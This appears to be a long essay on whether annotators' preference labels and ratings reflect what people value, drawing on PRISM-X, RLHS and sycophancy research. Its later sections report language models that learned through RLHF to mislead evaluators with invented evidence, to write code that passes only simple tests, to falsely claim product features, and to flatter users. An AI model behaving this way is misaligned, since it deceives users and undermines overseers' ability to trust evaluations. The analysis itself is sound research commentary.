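Specific requests better predicted how much weight participants gave length. After each conversation, participants wrote feedback, and some asked for shorter or longer answers. Those who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in later conversations. The estimated difference between someone who always asked for shorter answers and someone who never mentioned length is 3.5 points, large compared with the average weight of 5.56. But the researchers' keyword rules detected such requests from only 7%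 of participants and missed many indirect ones.

People's survey priorities and written feedback did little to help predict their individual choices. A model fitted to everyone's ratings put 65.8% of new pairs in the right order. Adding survey priorities did not detectably improve this accuracy, and adding written feedback raised it by 0.13 percentage points. Using a better general model, without any personal information, raised it by 1.11 percentage points.

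Adding people's own ratings from other conversations barely helped either, so the survey alone does not explain this. Participants differed in how much they favored longer responses, but about six conversations each were too few to measure any one person's taste precisely.

Language models have also struggled to predict people's choices from what they say about themselves. In *Drift* (2025), GPT-4-turbo read PRISM participants' self-descriptions and stated preferences, then predicted their individual preferences correctly about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing between two answers. A better model might predict more accurately from the same statements, so this figure is a minimum for how informative the statements are.

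### The same people two years later

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, carried out a stronger test of predictive validity. In September 2025, 530 of the original participants, from 52 countries, returned to compare four models:

- The **base** model was Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which Meta had already trained on preferences of its own.
- The **pooled** model was the base model after further training on the PRISM labels of all participants together.
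- The **personal** model also trained on PRISM labels, but learned a separate code for each participant from that person's ratings.
- The **prompted** model was an ordinary Llama model that received a written description of the participant.

The researchers hid the models' identities behind names such as "Model A" and reassigned the names for each of four conversation topics. Participants wrote an opening message, saw one answer from each model and picked their favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes before ranking them, rating each from 0 to 100 and saying how much they would pay for a weekly subscription.

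| Model | Picked after the first answer | Odds of being picked, relative to base | Rating, relative to base | Weekly price, relative to base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.8% | 1.46 | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | 1.31 | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | 0.80 | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Both models trained on PRISM labels beat the base model on first picks, rankings, ratings and prices (p < 0.001 for each). After the full conversations, their odds of ranking first were 1.7 and 1.6 times the base model's. With only two models to choose from, odds of 1.46 would mean that people picked the personal model over the base model 59% of the time.

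This is strong evidence that the labels recorded something lasting. If participants had clicked at random in 2023, training on their labels shouldn't have produced models that the same people preferred in a blind test two years later. The advantage also held in conversations about emotional wellbeing, a topic participants hadn't been asked to discuss in PRISM.

The preferences that lasted were mostly ones that participants shared. The odds for the personal model were only about 1.12 times those for the pooled model, equivalent to a 53% win rate. After correction for multiple tests, that difference narrowly missed statistical significance for first picks (p = 0.054), and it was not significant for final rankings. On the finer rating scale, the personal model led by a small but statistically significant 1.5 points.

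The prompted model is a rough test of whether descriptions in words can work as well as the personal model. Some participants had a version given only demographic facts such as their age, gender and employment, and others had one given a summary of their stated preferences and earlier conversations. The summary versions had an average rating of 59 and the demographic ones 52, compared with 65 for the personal model. So what people had said and chosen seems more useful than their demographics. But Kirk and colleagues caution that they used small models and didn't optimise the prompts, so larger models might make better use of a description.

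Participants in PRISM-X again rated chatbot answers for pay, which is the same kind of judgement that the labels recorded. About two-thirds of the original group didn't return. The results therefore support claims about what these participants will prefer in similar tasks, but don't show whether their labels predict how they treat honesty or kindness in the rest of their lives.

### Ratings, rankings and behaviour

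PRISM-X also compares ratings and rankings that the same person gave minutes apart. The model that a participant rated highest was also the one they ranked first in 68.8% of trials, compared with about 25% expected by chance with four models. Across the whole ranking, the average Kendall's tau was 0.57, where 1 is the same order, 0 is no relationship and −1 is the reverse order. Without ties, this means that ratings and rankings put about 79% of pairs of models in the same order.

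People's consistency limits how well anyone could predict their choices. Participants' own ratings identified their top-ranked model only 68.8% of the time. That figure is a fairer benchmark than 100% for GPT-4o, which identified the top-ranked model 40.1% of the time when given each participant's survey profile and full conversations.

Ratings agreed best with the prices people said they would pay, and the same model came top on both measures in 72.3% of cases. PRISM-X used a bidding method that makes honesty the best strategy when real money is involved. A random draw sets the price, and anyone who bid at least that much buys at the drawn price, so overbidding risks paying more than the product is worth to you and underbidding risks missing a good deal. But the bids were hypothetical, so participants had nothing to lose by bidding carelessly. The agreement with ratings may partly reflect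 people repeating the judgement they had just given.

Agreement was much lower between what people said and what they did. The researchers recorded which model participants spoke to first after reading the opening answers, and how much they wrote to each one. These signals picked out the same top model as people's explicit judgements only about 30–39% of the time. If each model were equally likely to come top on each measure, the kappas would be:

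- ratings and rankings: (0.688 − 0.25) / 0.75 ≈ 0.58
- judgements and behaviour: between (0.30 − 0.25) / 0.75 ≈ 0.07 and (0.39 − 0.25) / 0.75 ≈ 0.19

Kirk and colleagues reasonably conclude that researchers shouldn't rely solely on self-reported preferences, but participants' behaviour isn't a definitive record of preference either. Someone might write more to a model because they enjoy the conversation, or because it keeps misunderstanding them. They might speak first to a model whose answer annoyed them. Participants also had to talk to all four models, so they couldn't show a preference by leaving.

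A more convincing behavioural test would let people use several assistants for their own purposes for some months, then record which ones they kept. The researchers call for studies with real consequences. People choose a service for many reasons, which would complicate the results, but such a test would still be much more informative than counting characters.

### How much of the preference was for length

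The models trained on PRISM labels wrote longer first answers, averaging 355 characters, compared with 306 for the base model and 262 for the prompted model. Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of being picked by 1.57, so we can roughly estimate how much of each model's result we would expect from length alone.

| Model | Difference in length from base | Odds expected from length | Observed odds |
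|---|---|---|---|
| Personal and pooled | +49 characters | 1.57^0.49 ≈ 1.25 | 1.46 and 1.31 |
| Prompted | −44 characters | 1.57^−0.44 ≈ 0.82 | 0.80 |

On this estimate, length could explain almost all of the prompted model's disadvantage, most of the pooled model's advantage and over half of the personal model's. In the researchers' own analysis, the pooled model's advantage shrank considerably after they adjusted for length, and the prompted model was no longer significantly less likely to be picked or ranked first. The personal model still did significantly better than the base model on first picks, rankings and ratings.

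PRISM participants had already rewarded longer answers in 2023, although the researchers had told the models to stay under 50 words. So a lasting habit of picking longer answers would predict much of what happened in PRISM-X. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence against random clicking than against this habit.

People also responded to things other than length. GPT-5.4 scored the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits, including how specific the models' answers were. Among conversations of equal length, one extra point for specificity went with a rating 4.9 points higher. A reader could sensibly prefer concrete advice to platitudes, and concrete advice often takes more words. Flattery also went with higher ratings, by 2.2 points, so people wouldn't defend every preference in their ratings on reflection.

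Researchers could find out how much people want length itself by repeating the comparison with a fixed word limit for the models. Adjusting for length afterwards is less reliable because it can also remove the effect of the extra useful information in longer answers.

### Agreeing with an old statement

At the end of PRISM-X, participants reread what they had written in 2023 about how an AI model should behave. Of the 530, 488 (92%) agreed or strongly agreed that it still represented their preferences. Kirk and colleagues take this as a sign of stability. The result is notable because participants' experience had changed so much, with the share who used language models daily rising from 5% to 32%.

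However, they had the old statement in front of them when they answered. Agreeing with a sensible paragraph that you know you wrote is much easier than writing the same thing from scratch. Many of the statements asked for accurate, friendly or unbiased answers, and people might endorse such statements even if someone else had written them.

Suppose 92% of people whose preferences haven't changed would agree with their old statement, and so would 80% of people whose preferences have changed. One person's agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 1.15 (0.92/0.80) in favour of stability. The 80% figure is invented, but researchers could estimate something like it by showing some participants a stranger's statement. They could also ask people to write a new statement before seeing the old one.

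Participants could then edit their statements, and 248 of the 530 (47%) did. Since 488 had agreed that the old statement represented them, at least 206 people both agreed with their statement and changed it. Their edits averaged 121 characters across all 248 editors. Some only corrected spelling or grammar, while others added exceptions or dropped a rule. When the researchers grouped the preferences by topic, only the wish for personalised guidance had become significantly more common, rising from 42% to 50% of participants.

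The statements were probably fairly stable, but the 92% figure overstates the evidence for that. Their stability also doesn't validate the labels, because a participant could keep the same principles for two years and repeatedly rate answers by some other standard.

### Reasons for choices and principles for AI

An annotator's written reasons can reveal what a label leaves out. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset, in which a user wrote "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One answer asked the user to rephrase in English. The other, longer answer politely asked what the two invented words meant. The annotator preferred the longer answer, explaining that the shorter one seemed snarky and dismissive. Someone who saw only the label might conclude that the annotator wanted more detail.

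Bell and colleagues compared the reasons in HelpSteer2 with the statements that PRISM participants wrote before using the models. They counted how many texts contained at least one keyword for each theme.

| Theme | Reasons for choices (HelpSteer2) | Statements about AI (PRISM) |
|---|---|---|
| Directness | 14.2% | 8.3% |
| Factuality | 25.1% | 33.1% |
| Tone | 3.6% | 25.5% |
| Fairness | 0.7% | 11.5% |
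| Safety | 2.5% | 10.7% |
| Ethics | 1.8% | 9.1% |

People mentioned fairness, safety and ethics much more often when describing how AI should behave than when explaining a choice. Bell and colleagues think this is partly because models already behave acceptably in most conversations, so annotators have no reason to bring these subjects up.

But the two sources also asked different people different questions. HelpSteer2 annotators explained which of two answers was better. PRISM participants imagined instructing an AI model, and the question explicitly invited them to describe its personality and any content they didn't want to see. The table therefore can't show that an individual's reasons conflict with their principles, or how much of the gap comes from the wording of the question.

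PRISM participants wrote both statements about AI and feedback after their conversations, so the two can be compared for the same people. Kirk and colleagues list the 20 most common adjectives in each. "Harmful" appears 89 times in the 1,500 statements, or about six times per 100. It isn't among the top 20 in the feedback on roughly 8,000 conversations, so it appears there at most 127 times, or under two times per 100. "Polite" appears 79 times in the statements and is also missing from the top 20 in the feedback. The most common adjectives in the feedback are "helpful" and "informative".

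The contrast therefore can't be due only to different people taking part. The tasks still differ, and so do the lengths of the texts, so these counts don't show that people cared less about harm once they started chatting. They do suggest that a dataset of ordinary conversations will poorly reflect what people want an AI model never to do.

Bell and colleagues also asked people to compare two lists of principles for AI. They used a language model to write the first list, of ten principles, from HelpSteer2 labels alone. Half of the second list came from annotators' reasons and half from PRISM statements. The first list was mostly about style, such as giving detailed, well-structured answers, while the second also covered accuracy, harm and bias. Of the 51 people who compared the lists, 41 personally preferred the second, and 40 preferred it as a way to govern AI for the US population.

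Another 50 people rated the principles one at a time on a five-point scale of personal agreement, and there was no significant difference between the lists. Principles from the first list averaged 4.57 and those from the second 4.44. People evidently like both detailed answers and ethical conduct when they don't have to choose between them. Only the comparison of whole lists showed that the first one had left something out.

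### Asking people for the rules directly

Some projects ask the public directly what rules AI should follow, instead of collecting preference labels. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues describe an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. About 1,000 Americans submitted 1,127 statements proposing rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on each other's statements. The researchers turned the widely supported statements into a constitution for training a model.

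This approach has an advantage as evidence of values because people can name a principle that no pair of answers tested and say that it should apply in every conversation. Researchers also don't have to guess whether someone picked an answer for its honesty or its length. Participants in PRISM-X found it more acceptable to personalise AI using their written preferences or ratings (74 out of 100) than using methods that infer what they want from things like demographics or chat history (53).

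But votes on principles have many of the problems of other surveys. Participants cast about 34 votes each, so they considered only a small fraction of the proposals. Someone can support both "be honest" and "be kind" without saying what the chatbot should do when an honest answer would be unkind. People may also agree with a rule but imagine different applications of it. In PRISM's survey, 37 people gave every quality the same importance, so we can't tell which one they would put first.

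Kirk and colleagues showed PRISM's questions about importance in random order, and Chen and colleagues found no clear evidence that a question's position affected the answers. The average shift was at most 1.4 points out of 100. The lack of trade-offs is a more serious weakness that careful ordering can't fix.

Researchers can include trade-offs by asking people about rules and cases together. For a 2025 project on its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, OpenAI had about 1,000 people from several countries rank answers to contested requests and explain their rankings. The company then compared the results with the document. This method is closer to preference labelling than to a vote on principles, but the explanations make it easier to tell whether people disagree with a rule or only dislike an answer's style.

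Deliberative panels give people more time and information. In 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how chatbots should behave. Participants in these panels answer a survey, read balanced briefing materials, talk in small groups, question experts and then answer the survey again. Because they have thought about the questions by then, their final answers are less likely to be non-attitudes.

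The discussion can also change what researchers are measuring. After hearing experts, participants no longer represent a public that hasn't heard them, and a confident speaker may sway a small group. If people change their minds, their earlier labels might still have accurately recorded what they thought at the time. A panel is therefore better evidence of what people would think after discussion than of what they value now.

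Asking people directly what they value is most useful as a check on preference labels when the same people also do the labelling. Researchers could ask participants how a chatbot should weigh honesty against kindness, then show them pairs of answers in which the two conflict and length doesn't favour either side. If a participant says honesty should come first but repeatedly picks the kinder answer, the researchers could point out the mismatch and ask whether they stand by the principle or the picks. The participant might revise the principle, reject the earlier picks or explain an exception that neither measure had captured.

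The results of direct elicitation also need approval from the people they are supposed to represent. Bell and colleagues describe their lists as candidates for those affected to discuss and ratify, because language models wrote the final wording and no participant had endorsed it. Principles that researchers infer from labels need the same approval, because the people whose picks helped produce a rule such as "provide a detailed, well-explained answer" were never asked whether they agree with it.

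## Immediate approval and later judgement

Annotators usually judge an answer within minutes of reading it. They might judge it differently after checking the facts, following its advice or thinking it over. Researchers who want to know what people value have to decide which judgement to rely on.

### Rating advice before and after the outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of judgement in a simulated online shop. Each customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn the products' features only by asking a chatbot. The researchers trained two versions of a small language model to play the chatbot. One learned from judgements made at the end of the conversation, as in ordinary RLHF. The other learned from judgements made after a simulated customer had found out whether the purchase met the requirement. A larger language model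 made both sets of judgements in place of human annotators.

Then 200 people shopped, half with each chatbot. They rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on judgements after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
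| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The benefit was −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the requirement, 0 for buying nothing and 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product. More expensive suitable products scored lower than 1.

The chatbots' first ratings differed by 0.05, which is well within chance because, with about 100 people using each chatbot, the standard error of the gap is about 0.14. Their second ratings differed by 1.06. Random changes of mind are unlikely to explain the fall, because they should have affected both chatbots' ratings.

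An immediate rating depends on how the customer expects the purchase to turn out, and the chatbot can influence that expectation. In one of the researchers' examples, one chatbot falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution, while another admitted that none did. A false claim can raise an immediate rating, but not one given after the customer discovers the truth.

The experiment is strong evidence that immediate approval can poorly indicate whether people got what they wanted. It is weaker evidence about what people want, because the researchers assigned the requirements. The training judgements also came from a language model, and training on human judgements might not have produced such a misleading chatbot.

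In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), participants often changed their ratings of a model's answers after acting on them in everyday life, especially their ratings of accuracy and relevance. Some of these changes would probably have happened anyway, since participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* changed many of their choices without learning anything new.

### When approval rises and correctness doesn't

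Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how well people with little time could spot a model's mistakes before and after RLHF. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right, earning $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases.

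The researchers trained models on three different signals, none of which came from these evaluators.

| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions: votes from Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Questions: earlier human judgements, made without a time limit | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Programs: passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% |

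Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the second signal, evaluators did worse than if they had guessed between the two answers. The trained models learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. They also wrote programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones. The researchers had chosen simple tests as a signal because evaluators in a pilot study relied on them.

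With the second signal, approval of wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. If evaluators approve 75% of correct answers both before and after training, the likelihood ratio of an approval, in favour of the answer being correct, falls from about 1.8 (0.75/0.41) to about 1.15 (0.75/0.651). Approval becomes weaker evidence even though the evaluators are no less careful, because the model has become better at getting wrong answers approved. A finding that approval tracks quality in one model's answers therefore may not hold for the next model.

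Evaluators earned more for being right, so their errors don't show that they cared little about accuracy. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, and reading one in three minutes would have required about five times the usual adult speed. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. In effect, the experiment compared hurried human judgement with careful judgement by other people. Because the time limit was severe and the models were small by today's standards, the effect may differ in size with current models or annotators who take more time.

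### Flattery and willingness to apologise

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied it in advice about personal conflicts. They gave 11 language models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

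The researchers then ran three experiments with people in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined being the person the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and read an answer that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants talked with a chatbot about a real conflict from their past, and the chatbot either approved or disapproved of how they had behaved.

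Participants rated approving answers 9–15% higher in quality. In the live conversations, those who received approval also rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger for imagined conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received disapproval.

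This is good evidence that people can approve of an answer that makes them less willing to make amends, and it fits the higher ratings for flattery in PRISM-X. The experiments had no neutral answer for comparison, because the researchers found that people often took neutral answers as approval. The gap may therefore come partly from approval and partly from criticism. In the live conversations, nobody had established who was at fault, so being less willing to apologise wasn't always a mistake.

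The high ratings also don't show that participants cared more about flattery than honesty. Many described the approving chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Someone who values honest advice may rate flattery highly because they mistake it for honesty.

Shoppers who bought the wrong television soon found out, but someone whom a chatbot has wrongly persuaded that they owe no apology may never discover the mistake. They may still think the advice was good a month later, because it changed the judgement they would use to evaluate it.

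### From a slight bias to a flattering model

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how training can turn a modest preference for agreement into a strong tendency. They consider users who hold a false belief and a model that may either agree with it or correct it. In the simplest case, every agreeing answer receives one score and every correction another. Training then changes the odds of agreement as follows:

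odds after training = odds before training × exp(k × reward gap)

Here k measures how strongly training pushes the model towards high-scoring answers. Suppose annotators choose agreement over correction 62% of the time, which gives a reward gap of about 0.5. Suppose also that the model agrees with false beliefs 40% of the time before training. After training, it will agree 64% of the time if k is 2 and 83% of the time if k is 4. Someone who inferred the annotators' preferences from the model trained with k at 4 would greatly overestimate how much they liked agreement.

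The same formula reduces sycophancy when corrections score higher. To find out how often each case occurs, the researchers used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, they had public reward models score 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers repeatedly sampled answers and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on questions where corrections scored higher.

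Annotators might favour agreement because it seems kinder to the user, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that this bias is strongest when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, but they didn't test this. People who ask their own questions know best what they need from an answer, but if the suspicion is right, they are also the most likely to share the mistaken belief behind the question.

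### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

ChatGPT users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are judging answers to their own prompts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, after adding these ratings to its training rewards, the company released an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

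The GPT-4o update had done well in OpenAI's tests, and the small number of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later described the decision as "the wrong call". In its first statement about the update, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

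These ratings came from users, not paid annotators, so the case is only indirect evidence about preference labels. It also isn't a clean test of user ratings, because OpenAI had changed several things at once. Its early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company reversed its decision after two days of monitoring early use, internal signals and user feedback. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say whether the people who had liked the update changed their minds.

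### Does a later judgement have more authority?

In the simulated shop, the later rating was clearly better because customers wanted the same feature throughout, and the only change was that they had learned whether they got it. Informed-preference theories in philosophy extend this idea. According to these theories, what is good for a person depends on what they would want if they knew the relevant facts and thought about them clearly.

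In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed testing a desire by repeatedly and vividly bringing the relevant facts to mind. He called the desire rational if it would survive this process. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton gave the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. If he understood his condition, he would want himself to drink clear fluids instead.

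For preference labels, the view is most convincing when new information corrects an annotator's belief about the answer. For example, an annotator who cares about accuracy might approve an answer and later learn that it gave the wrong drug dose.

A judgement can also change because the person's standards have changed. Maya, who picked praise over candid criticism of her short story, might later become more ambitious and wish she had picked the criticism. Her first choice may still be an accurate record of what she valued at the time. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), members of the public made hypothetical decisions about who should receive a kidney, and their choices shifted over several days. The researchers concluded that the choices alone were not enough to explain why.

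Thinking longer can also make a judgement worse. In *Introspecting about Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Timothy Wilson and colleagues (1993) let students choose a poster to take home. Students who first had to write down why they liked or disliked the posters tended to choose different ones from the other students, and were less satisfied with them a few weeks later. They may have given too much weight to the reasons that were easiest to put into words. Annotators who have to explain their choices might do the same, for example by favouring a poem with a clear message over one they enjoy more.

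In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), the philosopher Connie Rosati objected that someone who had absorbed every relevant fact and experience might have become a very different person. It isn't obvious why that person's preferences should settle what is good for the original one. This objection matters less for modest corrections, such as learning that a television lacks 8K resolution, because they don't change a person's character.

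Experience can also mislead. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) classified more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Ratings were well below average in conversations where people had acted against their own values on the chatbot's advice, often by sending messages it had drafted, which they then regretted. But ratings were above average where people had adopted false beliefs. In a separate sample of conversations, some people had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of such beliefs, and most still held them.

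The low ratings result partly from how the researchers identified these cases, because expressions of regret were among the signs they looked for. The high ratings are more informative. They suggest that people can act on bad advice, suffer for it and still approve of it.

Another objection to informed-preference theories is that people may value the immediate experience of reading an answer. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for comforting words on the night after a funeral, and finds the reply sentimental when rereading it a month later. By then they are calmer but no longer need comfort, so their first judgement is probably better evidence of whether the reply did what they wanted. Similarly, a joke can be worth hearing even if it seems less funny when analysed later.

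This defence doesn't cover all enjoyment. A writer may enjoy praise only because they think it is sincere, and stop enjoying it once they learn that the chatbot praises every story. If they would still enjoy it, there is a better case that they value the encouragement itself.

A later judgement therefore deserves more weight when the person has learned something true and relevant and still wants the same thing from the answer. The passage of time alone isn't enough, and neither is evidence that an answer was bad for someone in the long run. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that developers should consider how chatbots affect people's thinking skills, relationships and independence over time. Those effects matter for well-being, but people can knowingly value things that are bad for them.

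### When a first impression is enough

A first impression is usually enough to judge something a person only wants to read, such as a poem or a joke. Even then, a label covers only one reading. An annotator might like a chatbot's cheerful opening that a user grows tired of after seeing it 20 times a day.

An immediate judgement can also be enough when annotators can check the relevant quality themselves, such as whether an answer is in the right language or within a word limit. For facts they can't easily verify, such as drug doses or legal deadlines, developers can have an expert check the answers before asking annotators which one they prefer, instead of waiting for the annotators to discover any errors later.

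Personal advice is harder because the person who took it, not an expert, has to judge whether a new career was worth the lower salary, and luck will affect the verdict. If a chatbot correctly recommends a treatment that works for 90% of patients, one patient in ten will still be disappointed. Luck averages out over many patients, so delayed ratings can still identify better advice, but any one rating may be misleading. Liang and colleagues propose showing annotators simulated outcomes to avoid real harm. This works only as well as the simulation, and their shop was unusually simple because each product either met the requirement or didn't.

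Moral questions may have no outcome that reveals the right answer. Someone who asks a chatbot whether they owe a friend an apology could instead rate its advice, read the friend's account of the argument and then rate the advice again. A comparison group could rate the advice twice without reading the friend's account, which would show how much ratings change when people learn nothing new.
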